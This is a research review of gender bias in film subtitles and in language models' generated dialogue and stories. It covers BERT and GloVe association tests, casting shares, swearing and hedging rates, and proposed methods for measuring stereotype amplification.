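Bertsch and colleagues suggest two reasons for the break around 1930. Sound film brought much more dialogue, and Hollywood adopted the Hays Code, a set of moral rules that discouraged films from discussing social questions such as women's place outside the home. Another possible reason is that the text of silent films comes from title cards instead of spoken lines. Title cards often narrate the story and introduce the characters, and they contain much less text. The two models with the clearest stereotypes may therefore have learned them from the text that least resembles film dialogue.

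Other tests, however, found slightly more evidence after 1950 of the "double bind", in which people like competent women less. The stereotype of the "angry black woman" appeared in the models for the 1960s, 1970s, 1990s and 2000s, but not in those for any decade before 1960. Bertsch and colleagues warn against concluding that early films were less racist. They think early films probably used slurs instead of the neutral terms and names in the test, so the models had little chance to learn any association with those terms and names.

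### Did film text add the bias?

According to the paper's abstract, continued training on OpenSubtitles "encodes additional bias into BERT". But FilmBERT, the model trained on the whole corpus, was tested only on filling in blanks, where its guesses became slightly more positive. The only support for the claim of added gender bias comes from the decade models and the statement that the original BERT has no significant association on any of the six tests.

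Bertsch and colleagues took that statement from May and colleagues, whose paper doesn't fully support it. The paper's main results are for a larger version of BERT, and even that model associated men with maths with a *p*-value of 0.00001, the lowest the procedure could produce.

Other researchers found strong associations in the smaller version of BERT, which Bertsch and colleagues say they used for the fill-in-the-blank test. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, ran the same six tests on it before any further training. Four results were significant, even at a stricter threshold, and the average effect size was 0.58, about the same as in the 1920s film model and higher than in any of the others. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) also reports significant bias in the original BERT on most of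 these tests.

If Meade and colleagues' baseline is right, training on films made most of the decade models less stereotyped than the model they started from. But the teams may have computed the embeddings differently, so their numbers are not strictly comparable. Running the original BERT and the film models through the same code would be an easy way to settle this.

Even with a correct baseline, a change in scores would not be enough to show that a model learned bias from film text, because further training on almost any text can change the scores. Meade and colleagues trained BERT on Wikipedia text in which they had balanced male and female words, and its average absolute effect size rose from 0.62 to 0.72. GPT-2 went from no significant gender associations to three after training on the same text. With film subtitles, these results would have looked like bias transfer. Meade and colleagues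 concluded that the test itself may be unreliable.

*What Changed?* (2022) similarly reports that training BERT on one collection of online comments weakened its association between men's names and careers, while training on another strengthened it. To attribute a change to film text in particular, researchers would need a comparison model trained on an equal amount of other text.

The comparison between decades is more reliable. All eleven models started from the same BERT and went through the same kind of training, so errors about the original model can't explain why the 1920s model differs from the 1970s one. The difference must come from the text or from random variation in training. BERT therefore probably picked up some associations from films, at least from the earliest ones, but it is unclear whether film text makes a model more stereotyped overall.

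These tests don't measure how characters speak, because the subtitles don't identify the speakers and BERT fills in blanks rather than writing dialogue. The tests can show that characters mention women together with family, but not that female characters apologise more or swear less.

### Models that knew only film subtitles

For one part of their study of Hollywood and Bollywood subtitles, Khadilkar and colleagues avoided the problem of BERT's earlier training by using GloVe, a simpler method that gives each word a single embedding based on the words that occur near it. They trained GloVe from scratch on the subtitles, so any association it learned came from that text.

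One comparison used two lists of twelve occupations. One list included "captain", "boss" and "architect", and the other "nurse", "nanny" and "receptionist". In Hollywood films, the first list was closer to words like "he" and "man", with a score of 0.46 for films from 1950 to 1969 and 0.41 for films from 2000 to 2020. Bollywood's score fell from 0.60 to 0.54. These declines are small enough that a different selection of films might have changed them.

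Genre made a much larger difference. Among Hollywood films made after 1990, the score was 0.59 for action films and 0.08 for romances. But the 2015 study by Ramakrishna and colleagues found that the gap between male and female characters' own speech did not differ significantly between genres. Films can therefore differ a lot in how they talk about men and women even when the gap between their male and female characters' speech is similar.

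Khadilkar and colleagues also trained four separate BERT models on the subtitles, one each for older and newer films from each industry, and had them complete the sentence "A beautiful woman should have ... skin." The original BERT's top prediction was "soft", and "fair" was not among its top five. After training, the top prediction of all four models was "fair". One sentence is weak evidence, and there was no comparison with other text, but all four models changed in the same way.

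When filling in a blank with a woman's occupation, the model trained on Bollywood films from 1950 to 1969 listed "prostitute" and "servant" first. The model trained on Bollywood films from 2000 onwards listed "doctor" first. But the model trained on newer Hollywood films also listed "prostitute", after "lawyer", "doctor" and "nurse".

### Asking film characters about men and women

Chi and colleagues studied film characters' opinions using MovieSum scripts for films released between 1990 and 2019, with equal numbers from each decade and a range of genres. Each of their 734 "agents" was a prompt that had a language model answer as one lead character. Classified by the actor's gender, 484 of the characters were male and 250 were female.

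OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then answered three questions from the World Values Survey for each character. The survey has covered people's beliefs in many countries since 1981. The questions were whether men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, whether men make better political leaders, and whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl.

Female agents disagreed more than male agents with all three statements. The *t* values (the difference between two averages divided by its standard error) were 11.2 for jobs, 15.6 for political leaders and 14.8 for university. Given the number of characters, these correspond to gaps of roughly 0.9, 1.2 and 1.2 standard deviations. If the answers about political leaders followed bell curves, a randomly chosen male agent would agree more than a randomly chosen female agent about four times in five.

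These tests treat every character as independent, although there are between four and five from each film. Characters in the same story tend to have related views, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge, so the true uncertainty is greater. But the gaps are so large that they would probably remain after accounting for this.

The researchers compared the agents with real Americans who answered the survey in the same decades. On a five-point scale where higher numbers mean more agreement, the agents scored 0.77 points lower than real people on political leaders, 1.21 points lower on university, and 1.57 points higher on jobs. It would be odd for characters to be much more egalitarian than the public about politics and education but much less so about work. The reversal might come from a mismatch between the answer scales of the survey and the simulation, which would be worth checking.

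Those three comparisons measure the level of agreement, not the gap between men and women. The conclusion that films exaggerate the gap comes from a chart of averages by decade, where the agents' answers are further apart than real people's and vary more from one decade to the next. Chi and colleagues attribute this to storytelling, in which heroes express values meant to be admired and villains express values meant to be rejected. That would account for a wide range of opinions, but it would separate men from women only if male characters expressed more of the rejected opinions.

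### Did the attitudes come from the scripts?

Chi and colleagues argue that the gender gap emerged from the characters' behaviour, but the names in the prompts could already reveal who was male or female. The model's notes on each character probably reveal it too, since screenplays often call people "he" or "she". One note the researchers quote describes a character who exercises authority "in male-dominated settings", a phrase people use far more often about women than about men.

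Once the model has guessed a character's gender, it can answer from associations about men and women it learned in training. The prompt may encourage such stereotyped answers, whatever the script contains, because it instructs the model to describe the kind of person who would choose each answer, and later not to overthink and to rely on "fast, intuitive" thinking.

Chi and colleagues propose two checks but have not yet run them. One is to give the model only a character's basic details, such as name, age and period. If characters named Susan and James still differ as much without their scripts, the gap comes mostly from the model. The other is to classify opinions directly from the dialogue, without having a model play the character. A third useful check would be to swap men's and women's names and pronouns throughout the scripts and notes. If the answers followed the new names, the characters'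 behaviour would have little effect on the answers.

Even if the attitudes do come from the scripts, the study doesn't show what a model learns from being trained on them, because GPT-5-mini was already trained and received the film material in its prompt. The experiment therefore didn't test the reasonable suggestion that models trained on films may inherit exaggerated gender gaps. It also measured opinions, and a character who firmly believes in equality can still speak in a stereotyped way, for example by apologising constantly.

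### From film text to generated output

No one seems to have trained a model on film dialogue, had it write lines for men and women, and published counts of the swearing, hedging or apologies in each group's lines. Occhipinti and colleagues gave only one example of a male character swearing, and Khadilkar and colleagues checked only whether their generated lines seemed real.

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from what current models write. It compares what eight models say about gender roles with whom they cast in those roles. When asked directly who usually does 22 jobs and household tasks, five general-purpose models gave answers that averaged 44 percent male. When asked to write a film, podcast or other piece about a person doing the same tasks, they made about 66 percent of the characters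 male. The change was largest for cooks, from 16 to 79 percent.

Studies of film and television put men's share at about 75 percent, and Kazemi and colleagues attribute the models' shift to training on text derived from such media. They did not test this by training a model with and without that text. The shift was small and not significant when the models wrote in English about people in India, Kenya or Nigeria, and much larger in Hindi and Yoruba. If films were the main cause, one might expect a strong effect in English, the language of Hollywood.

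Unlike the other models in the study, UlizaLlama3, a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted to Swahili, cast slightly more women in the writing task than its direct answers would suggest. Its developers had trained it further on conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers. Another model, adapted from the same base to Nigerian languages, shifted strongly towards men. This suggests a relatively small amount of extra training text can affect which gender a model writes about, although the two models also differ in language and country. Neither result covers how the characters speak.

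Dialogue generators also produce gendered words that the conversation doesn't call for. *Queens are Powerful too* (2019) gives an example from a model trained on conversations in a fantasy game. Someone asks a character whether it remembers being a man or a woman, and the model answers, "i am not a man. i am a man of the forest." The model was not trained on film dialogue, so the example shows only that researchers can measure such habits in generated lines.

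The experiment closest in design to the missing one is in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* by Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026). They trained a small BERT-like model on 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered. The training text included subtitles, children's books, Wikipedia and transcripts of adults talking to children. Male words such as "he" and "man" were twice as common as female ones.

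They then trained the same model from scratch on a balanced version of the text. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. This made the collection 59 percent larger, so to control for size they trained another model on the original text plus as many randomly chosen duplicates as there were added copies. The balanced text clearly reduced the model's preference for stereotyped sentences, and the duplicates reduced it only a little. Since the main difference between the two enlarged collections was gender balance, the imbalance in the original text must have caused part of the bias.

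Subtitles made up only part of that collection, and the tests covered other kinds of stereotype besides gender. The tests also don't show how characters written by the model would speak, because it only had to choose between ready-made sentences. Other small models trained on this kind of corpus do write text, and they can produce toxic language and hate speech, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). The project's organisers have released a cleaned version of the data, but they don't report who does the swearing.

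### An experiment that could settle the matter

A decisive experiment would train one copy of a model on original film scripts and another on gender-balanced ones, then compare the dialogue they write. The scripts would need speaker names and gender labels. The Cornell corpus has both, and MovieSum could be used if gender labels were added from cast lists.

Researchers could make a mirrored copy of each script in which every man becomes a woman and every woman a man, with new names, pronouns and forms of address. Together, the originals and copies would contain each line once from a man and once from a woman, so the speaker's gender would no longer help a model trained on them predict a swear word or an apology. Exchanging only the gendered words in subtitles, as Trhlik and colleagues did with their text, would not have this effect, because the speakers would stay the same. If a man says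 "She's late, damn it", the exchange produces "He's late, damn it", but a man is still swearing.

Some mirrored lines would be strange, such as a man saying that he is pregnant, and researchers would have to remove them from both versions. The comparison model should train on two copies of the original scripts, so that both models get the same amount of text. A third model, trained on transcripts of real conversations, could show whether films have a stronger effect than ordinary speech.

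Mirroring equalises how much men and women speak, how they speak and how others talk about them. To test the effect of the amount of speech alone, researchers could instead remove some of the men's scenes until both genders had the same number of words, without changing how either speaks. If the gap in swearing stayed the same, men's larger share of the dialogue would not be its cause.

The choice of model also matters. An existing language model has already learned associations about men and women from books and websites, and training it on a few thousand scripts may not change them. A model trained from scratch starts without these associations but needs more text to write well. MovieSum's 2,200 screenplays would come to about 44 million words if each had 20,000, less than half of the collection Trhlik and colleagues used. A model trained only on these screenplays might write clumsy lines,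 but the swear words in them would still be easy to count. Using both kinds of model would show whether the scripts can create a gap and whether they can change one that already exists.

Each model would then write the same scenes twice, with only the speaker's gender changed. If men swore four times per thousand words and women twice after training on the original scripts, but both swore three times after training on the balanced scripts, the original scripts would have caused the gap. If men still swore twice as often after the balanced training, the cause would have to be the model's earlier training or the wording of the test scenes. If neither model showed a gap, the pattern in the scripts would not have reached the output.

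Detecting the difference in this example nine times out of ten would take about 32,000 words per gender from each model, if swear words occurred independently of one another. They come in bursts, so several times as much text would be safer, but generating it takes little compute. Random differences between training runs are a bigger problem, so the researchers would need to train each version several times. Trhlik and colleagues needed about 30 hours on a graphics processor for each of their small models, so a university group could afford the repeated training.

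## How do current language models write male and female speech?

Companies trained general-purpose chat models on websites, books and program code as well as subtitles, then trained them further to be polite assistants. Tests can show what these models write for men and women, but not how much of it comes from film. Researchers have studied how the models choose a character's gender far more often than how they write male and female characters' speech.

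### Asking a model to sound masculine or feminine

The most direct evidence about speech comes from *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, October 2026), in which 1,060 American adults chatted with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. Each person had five three-minute chats with the same model, which produced 5,264 usable conversations. For each chat, the model received a random number from 0 ("very masculine") to 6 ("very feminine") and an instruction to let it shape tone, wording and style. The prompt gave no examples of masculine or feminine language, so the model had to produce its own version of both.

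The models could not give a name, state a gender or use emojis, and no message could exceed 200 characters. Some chats had a set topic (sports, relationships or commuting) and others had none. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. After each chat, they rated their partner on the same seven-point scale and explained their choice.

| Instruction to the model | Its number | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
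| Very masculine | 0 | 1.76 |
| Moderately masculine | 1 | 1.98 |
| Slightly masculine | 2 | 2.27 |
| Neither masculine nor feminine | 3 | 2.73 |
| Slightly feminine | 4 | 3.52 |
| Moderately feminine | 5 | 3.88 |
| Very feminine | 6 | 4.27 |

The average rating rose at every step from "very masculine" to "very feminine", so people noticed the differences in the models' writing. If the ratings at each of those two levels followed a bell curve, a random "very feminine" chat would get a higher rating than a random "very masculine" one about 89 percent of the time. Neighbouring levels were much harder to tell apart.

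When told to be neither masculine nor feminine, the models averaged 2.73, slightly on the masculine side. With a standard error of 0.05, chance is an unlikely explanation. Fadaei and colleagues connect this result with the tendency to treat men as the default person. They also point out that asking for neutrality is different from giving no instruction, so the figure doesn't show how masculine or feminine these models sound in ordinary use.

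When instructed to be feminine, the models wrote longer messages with interjections such as "aww" and called people "sweetie" or "darling". Participants described this style as warm or cheerful, though some found it annoying. When instructed to be masculine, the models wrote shorter, more direct messages. Some participants called these logical and others called them rude, and one described a "very masculine" Mistral partner as a "gym bro".

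The endearments resemble those in film scripts, where "dear" and "honey" are typical of conversations between women. Swearing, one of the clearest markers of male characters in films, is not among the cues the paper reports. But its examples come from selected transcripts and comments, and the researchers did not count any speech markers.

People also judged the models by the topic of conversation. When the models were instructed to be masculine, chats about sports got the most masculine ratings and chats about relationships got the least masculine. One participant rated a "very feminine" chat partner as slightly masculine because it discussed mixed martial arts knowledgeably and sounded "like my husband or brother".

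### Why the extremes seemed mild

The instructions covered all six points of the scale, but the average ratings spanned only 2.5 points. Fadaei and colleagues suggest that people may understand words like "very" differently, especially after a short chat, and that some were reluctant to apply a stereotype. One participant chose the midpoint because "both men and women can enjoy basketball". An average near the middle can also hide a split between high and low ratings.

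Part of the effect comes from the limits of the rating scale. Nobody can rate a partner as more feminine than "very feminine", so any disagreement about a chat at that end of the scale pulls its average towards the middle.

The medians, however, suggest that the two ends of the scale differ. For "very feminine" chats the median rating was 5, so at least half of the ratings were "moderately feminine" or stronger, and a minority of low ratings lowered the average. For "very masculine" chats the median was 2, or "slightly masculine", so the masculine style itself seems to have been mild. This may be because short, direct messages don't stand out in a chat where every message is short, or because the models' training discourages swearing and rudeness, which might otherwise have served as masculine cues.

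The experiment shows that the models can reproduce the stereotypes on request. A screenwriter who asks for lines for "Susan, a police captain" is not asking for stereotypes, and the model might write Susan's lines without any gendered style. The experiment also used a temperature of 0, which can exaggerate small differences in style.

### Writing to a man or a woman

A model may also change its style depending on its audience. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), Pauli, Barrett and colleagues asked 13 models for 150 pairs of persuasive messages. The two requests in a pair differed only in the recipient's gender. For example, one requested a message asking "my female coworker" to swap lunch shifts, and the other requested the same message for "my male coworker". GPT-4o compared the two messages on 19 qualities. It judged each pair twice, once in each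 order, so that a preference for the first or second text would cancel out.

All 13 models followed much the same pattern. Their messages to women were more affectionate, polite and focused on the relationship, while those to men were more direct and focused on the goal. When Llama 3.3 invited a brother to learn a language, it began "Hey bro" and mentioned careers, but its message to a sister mentioned "quality time" instead. GPT-4o could also tell who the recipient was from words like "bro", so its own associations may have influenced some of the scores.

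On its own, this pattern would make the man politer than the woman in a generated conversation between them, because he is the one addressing a woman. In film scripts, however, polite words are more typical of women's lines. The requests never gave the sender's gender, so the study can't show which pattern would be stronger if a model were given both speakers' genders.

### Who becomes the main character

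Unless the user has specified a character's gender, a model has to assign one before it can write gendered speech. Kazemi and colleagues found that the models they tested cast more men in scripts and other media than the models' direct answers implied. On a scale from -2 (male) to +2 (female), the average shift was 0.72 towards men (95 percent confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10). Among the general-purpose models, the shift ranged from 0.52 for GPT-5.1 to 1.09 for an early Llama 3 model.

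The result depended heavily on the language of the request. In the male shares below, a script with no clear main character counts as half male.

| Language and nationality in the request | Shift towards men | Male share in the written media |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Indian | 1.36 | 84% |
| Yoruba, Nigerian | 1.27 | 72% |
| Swahili, Kenyan | 0.64 | 62% |
| English, American | 0.44 | 51% |
| Hausa, Nigerian | 0.39 | 50% |
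| English, Kenyan | 0.37 | 51% |
| English, Nigerian | 0.30 | 51% |
| English, Indian | 0.23 | 51% |

The last four shifts in the table are not statistically significant. The male share in English is 51.3 percent for all four nationalities, probably because the researchers pooled the English scripts. If they did, the differences between the four English rows come only from the direct answers.

Grammar may explain part of the result in Hindi. In the Hindi example that the paper prints, the request for a doctor character uses the word *vyakti* ("person"), a grammatically masculine noun that also makes the verb masculine, so the wording may have suggested a man. Grammatical gender can't explain the Yoruba result, since Yoruba has none.

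### Does the male share come from film?

The male share in the models' scripts averaged about 66 percent across languages, similar to the roughly 75 percent in film and television. But it was about half in the English scripts and higher than the film figure in the Hindi ones, so the similarity exists only in the average and doesn't show that film is the cause.

The models' writing also matches films poorly on individual roles. Kazemi and colleagues cite an international study of films in which women were 9.5 percent of political officials and 15.7 percent of doctors. On the scale Kazemi and colleagues used, their eight models made about 33 percent of legislators and 42 percent of doctors female. Both shares were higher than the models' direct answers implied, though scripts with no clear main character may account for some of the increase. For playing with children, the male share rose from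 about 17 percent in the direct answers to 63 percent in the writing.

A 75 percent male share can also arise without film. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) uses an earlier survey in which 1,327 people continued a one-line story about a talking animal. About 40 percent of the stories called the animal "he" and 13 percent called it "she", so when people gave it a gender, they chose male about three quarters of the time. Films may have shaped that habit, but so may children's books and everyday speech, and a language model learns from all of them.

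### Asking for more women

Kazemi and colleagues then added one of three instructions to the writing requests. They told the model to make representation diverse and balanced, not to default to a male protagonist, or to match the people who really do the job in that country.

The first two instructions produced more women, so many that they outnumbered men on every model except UlizaLlama3, the Swahili one. The instructions also changed which roles women got. Without an instruction, the correlation between GPT-5.1's characters and the views of people surveyed in the four countries was 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. It fell to -0.22 with the request for balance and to -0.09 with the warning about male protagonists. A negative value means that the model tended to give women the roles that people associate with men, and vice versa.

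The instruction to be realistic avoided the overshoot but did not reliably bring the characters closer to the survey results. The researchers didn't test an unrelated instruction, so adding any extra sentence could have caused some of the change.

The right balance is also unclear. Matching the survey would preserve the beliefs people hold now, while an equal split would reflect the developers' values. Kazemi and colleagues leave that choice to the people who use the models and those affected by them.

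### Why other studies find too many women

Several studies have found the opposite imbalance. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a person in one of 106 occupations. The prompts specified only the occupation and asked for the main character's full name, from which a program inferred gender. Each model wrote 75 stories per occupation. In most models, 65 to more than 80 percent of the main characters were women. At least 80 percent of the characters were women in 35 occupations, and at least 80 percent were men in only five.

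The stereotypes about occupations remained. Chen and colleagues ranked the jobs from most male to most female in each model's stories and compared the order with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the largest Gemma 2 model, tau was 0.72. If there were no ties, the two rankings matched on 86 percent of the pairs. With American employment figures instead of people's ratings, tau was 0.62, or about 81 percent of the pairs. A model can therefore make most mechanics and most nurses women and still make mechanics male more often than nurses.

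Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra women come from the training that companies use to make models helpful and harmless. They note that 82 percent of stories by GPT-2 XL, which was released before such training became common, had a male lead. But GPT-2 XL is also smaller than newer models and learned from older text. Comparing one model before and after this training would be a fairer test.

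*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) likewise found somewhat too many women when models invented workers in 41 occupations. Women were most over-represented among engineers, software developers and other high-status professionals, while manual labour remained strongly male. Similarly, in the scripts in Kazemi and colleagues' study, women were more common among doctors and legislators than the models' own answers implied.

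Much of the conflict arises because the studies compare different things. Kazemi and colleagues measured a shift away from the models' direct answers, which in English ended near an even gender split. Ten of their 22 roles were household activities, for which the direct answers were often strongly female. Chen and colleagues covered only paid occupations, worked in English and required a named individual. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the nationality and language in their requests and the way each study identified gender also mattered.

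The number of stories a model writes at a time may also matter. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gap of only about 2 percent between men and women in stories about 25 occupations, even before any correction. With the correction applied, Claude produced exactly 12 women and 12 men for 21 of the occupations. If each character's gender were an independent coin toss, about four of the 25 would split evenly. Claude must have balanced each set as a whole, which it can't do when every story is a separate request.

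The surplus of female characters largely disappears when the characters have no occupation. Finkley and colleagues had six models continue a story about a talking animal 23,800 times. The animal was male in 40.6 percent of the stories and female in 2.2 percent. The rest used "it", no pronoun or, occasionally, "they". When the animal had a gender, it was male about 95 percent of the time for the models, compared with 75 percent for people. GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65 percent of all its stories, the highest share of the six.

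Language models may treat an engineer and a talking bear differently because companies tried to correct stereotypes about human occupations but did not think of animal stories. Finkley and colleagues suspected this from the start, and their results are consistent with it, though other differences between the models could also explain the results.

A strong association can even lead a model to contradict the text it is continuing. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse. The model made the nurse a woman by default, and sometimes did so even when the story began with a nurse "and his partner".

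### Traits and emotions

A character's personality also affects how they speak, and language models have long assigned traits unevenly by gender. In 2021 Lucy and Bamman studied stories generated by GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. According to Finkley and colleagues' summary, GPT-3 described female characters mainly by their appearance and associated male characters with power. Female characters also appeared more often in stories about family.

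Later work instead gave the model a trait and examined the gender of the characters it wrote about. For *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) collected about 148,000 simple children's stories from five models. About 72 percent of the gendered words in GPT-4o's stories were male when the request included no trait, compared with about 64 percent when it included one.

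In four of the five models, traits that psychologists list as stereotypically feminine, such as empathy, shifted the stories towards women, and stereotypically masculine ones, such as assertiveness, shifted them towards men. Pleasant traits tended to bring in more women even when they were stereotypically masculine. But Masoudian and colleagues counted gendered words across the whole story, so the figures don't show which character had the trait. For example, a story about an assertive girl and her three brothers would count as mostly male.

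Models also stereotype emotions by gender. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024) found that they link women with sadness, fear and joy, and men with anger and pride. This could make male characters swear more even if models don't directly link men with swear words. Jay found that people swear mostly out of anger or frustration, so if a model makes a husband angry and his wife sad in the same quarrel, he has more reason to swear.

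Role-play shows a model's language more closely because the model writes in the character's voice. For *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), Kumar, Gautam and colleagues had six models write as a male or female worker in India, such as a teacher preparing a lesson plan. Most prompts also described a personality trait. Half of the 23,400 texts were in English and half were in Hindi.

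The researchers scored each sentence by comparing embeddings, much as the association test for BERT does. A positive score means the sentence is closer to stereotypically male words, such as "decisive" and "engineer", than to stereotypically female ones, such as "empathetic" and "caregiver". They gave each text the score of its most extreme sentence in either direction.

Male characters' texts scored as more masculine than those of characters with no stated gender, and female characters' texts scored as more feminine. Some personality traits had a larger effect than stated gender. Psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) moved the language towards the male words, and emotionality moved it towards the female words. This supports the suspicion that a generator conditioned only on personality, such as Xu and colleagues' system, can produce gendered language.

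The details are harder to interpret. Agreeableness and honesty also moved the language towards the male words, about as much as psychopathy did. Agreeableness and psychopathy are nearly opposites, so adding any personality description may have shifted the language. The score also mixes subject with style, so "I am an engineer" would probably score as masculine however politely the character said it.

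### Swearing, hedging and safety training

None of these studies counted how often male and female characters swear, hedge or apologise in generated scripts. Such counts seem to be missing for current models generally, not just those trained on film. There is some evidence on how much the models swear and hedge overall.

Chat models swear much less than people. Their safety training rewards harmless answers, which discourages profanity. *When Detection Fails* (2025) compared tweets by people with tweets by language models and found that those with swear words were almost always by people, although only about 3.5 percent of the human tweets contained one. After fine-tuning on other people's tweets, the models swore about as often as people. Even fine-tuning on tweets mild enough to pass OpenAI's content filter made the models swear again.

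Safety training therefore seems to suppress swearing without removing what the model has learned about it. Someone who fine-tunes a chat model on film scripts to make its dialogue livelier may restore the swearing, and perhaps also the difference between men's and women's swearing. The tweet study did not separate authors by gender, so this remains a guess.

Models from different companies also differ widely in how much profanity they generate. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) compared real conversations involving online bullying with model-generated versions. GPT used far less profanity than the real participants. xAI's Grok used far more, with profanity in about 38 percent of the bullies' messages. In both models' conversations, bullies and their supporters still swore more than the other participants.

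The same could happen with gender, with male characters still swearing more than female characters even though both swear less. Suppose that without safety training a model's male characters would swear four times per thousand words and its female characters twice, and that the training cuts both rates by 95 percent. Men would then swear 0.2 times per thousand words and women 0.1, which is still a ratio of two to one, but a reader would hardly notice. If swear words occurred independently, a researcher would need about 16,000 words from each gender to detect the original gap nine times out of ten, and about 315,000 to detect the gap after training. A small sample with no visible gap is therefore weak evidence that the model treats men and women alike.

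Current models seem to hedge too much. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) looked at politeness that builds rapport, for example through compliments or interest in the other person, and politeness that avoids imposing, through hedges and indirect requests. The models relied too heavily on the second kind, even in situations where people prefer the first.

If that habit carries over into fiction, both male and female characters will hedge more than real people do. A tough detective who says "I was wondering if you could possibly tell me where you were last night" would sound wrong, but not because of a gender stereotype. The gap between men and women could shrink if the model softens everyone's lines equally, or grow if it makes an exception for tough men. The study didn't compare male and female speakers, so it can't show which happens.

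## How can gender stereotyping in generated dialogue be measured?

In a speaker-swap test, a researcher has a model write the same scene once with a male speaker and once with a female speaker, then compares the lines. One pair of scenes shows very little, because most models respond differently each time they get the same request. A useful test needs many scenes, many versions of each, and a list of speech markers chosen in advance.

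### Setting up the scenes

The researcher starts by writing perhaps 100 short scenes, such as a police captain learning that a suspect has escaped or a driver finding a car blocking the garage. Each scene gives the characters' ages, jobs and relationship and explains what has just happened. Only the speaker's name and pronouns change between versions, so a difference in the generated lines can't come from a difference in the situation.

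Names suggest age, class and ethnicity as well as gender, so a test needs several names for each gender. Comparing scenes about James with the same scenes about Robert also helps, because any gap between them must come from something other than gender. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model that should not differ.

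A name alone may be too weak a gender cue. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one with hedges, tag questions and "we", and the other more direct. Models tended to answer the first style in plainer, less formal language, but signing the requests with a man's or woman's name had virtually no effect. A character's name matters more to a scene than a signature does to an email, but some prompts should still state the gender outright. Any sample lines in the prompt must be identical for both genders.

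The listener's gender should vary too. If a husband is arguing with his wife and the researcher changes only the husband's gender, the scene becomes an argument between two women, and real people talk differently with the other gender than with their own. Each speaker should therefore address a man in half of the versions and a woman in the other half.

### Counting and comparing

Generating 20 versions of each scene for each gender produces 4,000 scripts from 100 scenes. If the speaker has 50 words in each script, that gives 100,000 words of dialogue per gender. The sampling temperature should match the intended use, since it can change the gap between the genders.

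The researcher then counts each marker in the speaker's own lines and divides by the number of words. The researcher can also use the same scripts to measure how the other character talks about the speaker and, if the prompt doesn't set a length, how much each gender speaks.

Suppose the men swear 300 times and the women 100 times. Their profanity rates are 3 and 1 per thousand words, a ratio of 3. If swear words occurred independently, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm would be

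$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{300}+\frac{1}{100}}\approx 0.115$$

and the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio would run from 2.4 to 3.8. But 20 versions of the same car chase resemble one another, so they contain less information than 20 different scenes.

To allow for this, the researcher draws 100 scenes at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, keeps all versions of each scene together, and recalculates the ratio from the scenes drawn. The researcher repeats this several thousand times. The confidence interval is the range spanned by the middle 95 percent of the ratios.

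Standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be more than three times the usual ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations. If the error in the example tripled, the interval would run from 1.5 to 5.9. Men would still clearly swear more, but the size of the gap would be very uncertain.

Generating repeated versions of each scene reduces the noise within it. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging over repeated answers to a 164-problem coding test cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 percentage points to 1 or 2. But repetition can't make up for having too few scenes.

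The closest published study of current models varies the listener's gender instead of the speaker's. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write bedtime stories for a son or a daughter. They also varied the storyteller and the family's country of origin, requested five stories for each combination, and kept 62,873 stories. Words about agency, such as those for achievement and assertiveness, appeared 34.9 times per thousand words in stories for sons and 32.1 times in stories for daughters. Words about communion, meaning warmth and connection to others, appeared 46.0 times per thousand words in stories for sons and 49.3 times in stories for daughters.

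GPT-4.1 used slightly more agency words for sons in some of the five rounds and slightly more for daughters in others, so a single round could have suggested a difference in either direction. Because the counts cover whole stories, they don't show how the characters speak.

### Did the model exaggerate the corpus?

Amplification can be expressed as the male-to-female ratio in the output divided by the ratio in the corpus:

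$$A=\frac{m_{\text{output}}/f_{\text{output}}}{m_{\text{corpus}}/f_{\text{corpus}}}$$

Here *m* and *f* are men's and women's rates for a marker. A value of 1 means the relative gap is unchanged, and a value above 1 means it has grown.

Suppose men in a film corpus swear 6 times per thousand words and women 4 times. In dialogue generated by a model trained on that corpus, men swear 3 times per thousand words and women once. The ratio of men's rate to women's doubles from 1.5 in the corpus to 3 in the output, so amplification is 2, even though both men and women swear less than in the films.

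Other definitions of amplification give different answers for the same numbers. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of English learners, subtracts the gap in the data from the gap in the model's predictions. In the swearing example, men use two more swear words per thousand than women in both the corpus and the output, so the result is zero, meaning no amplification.

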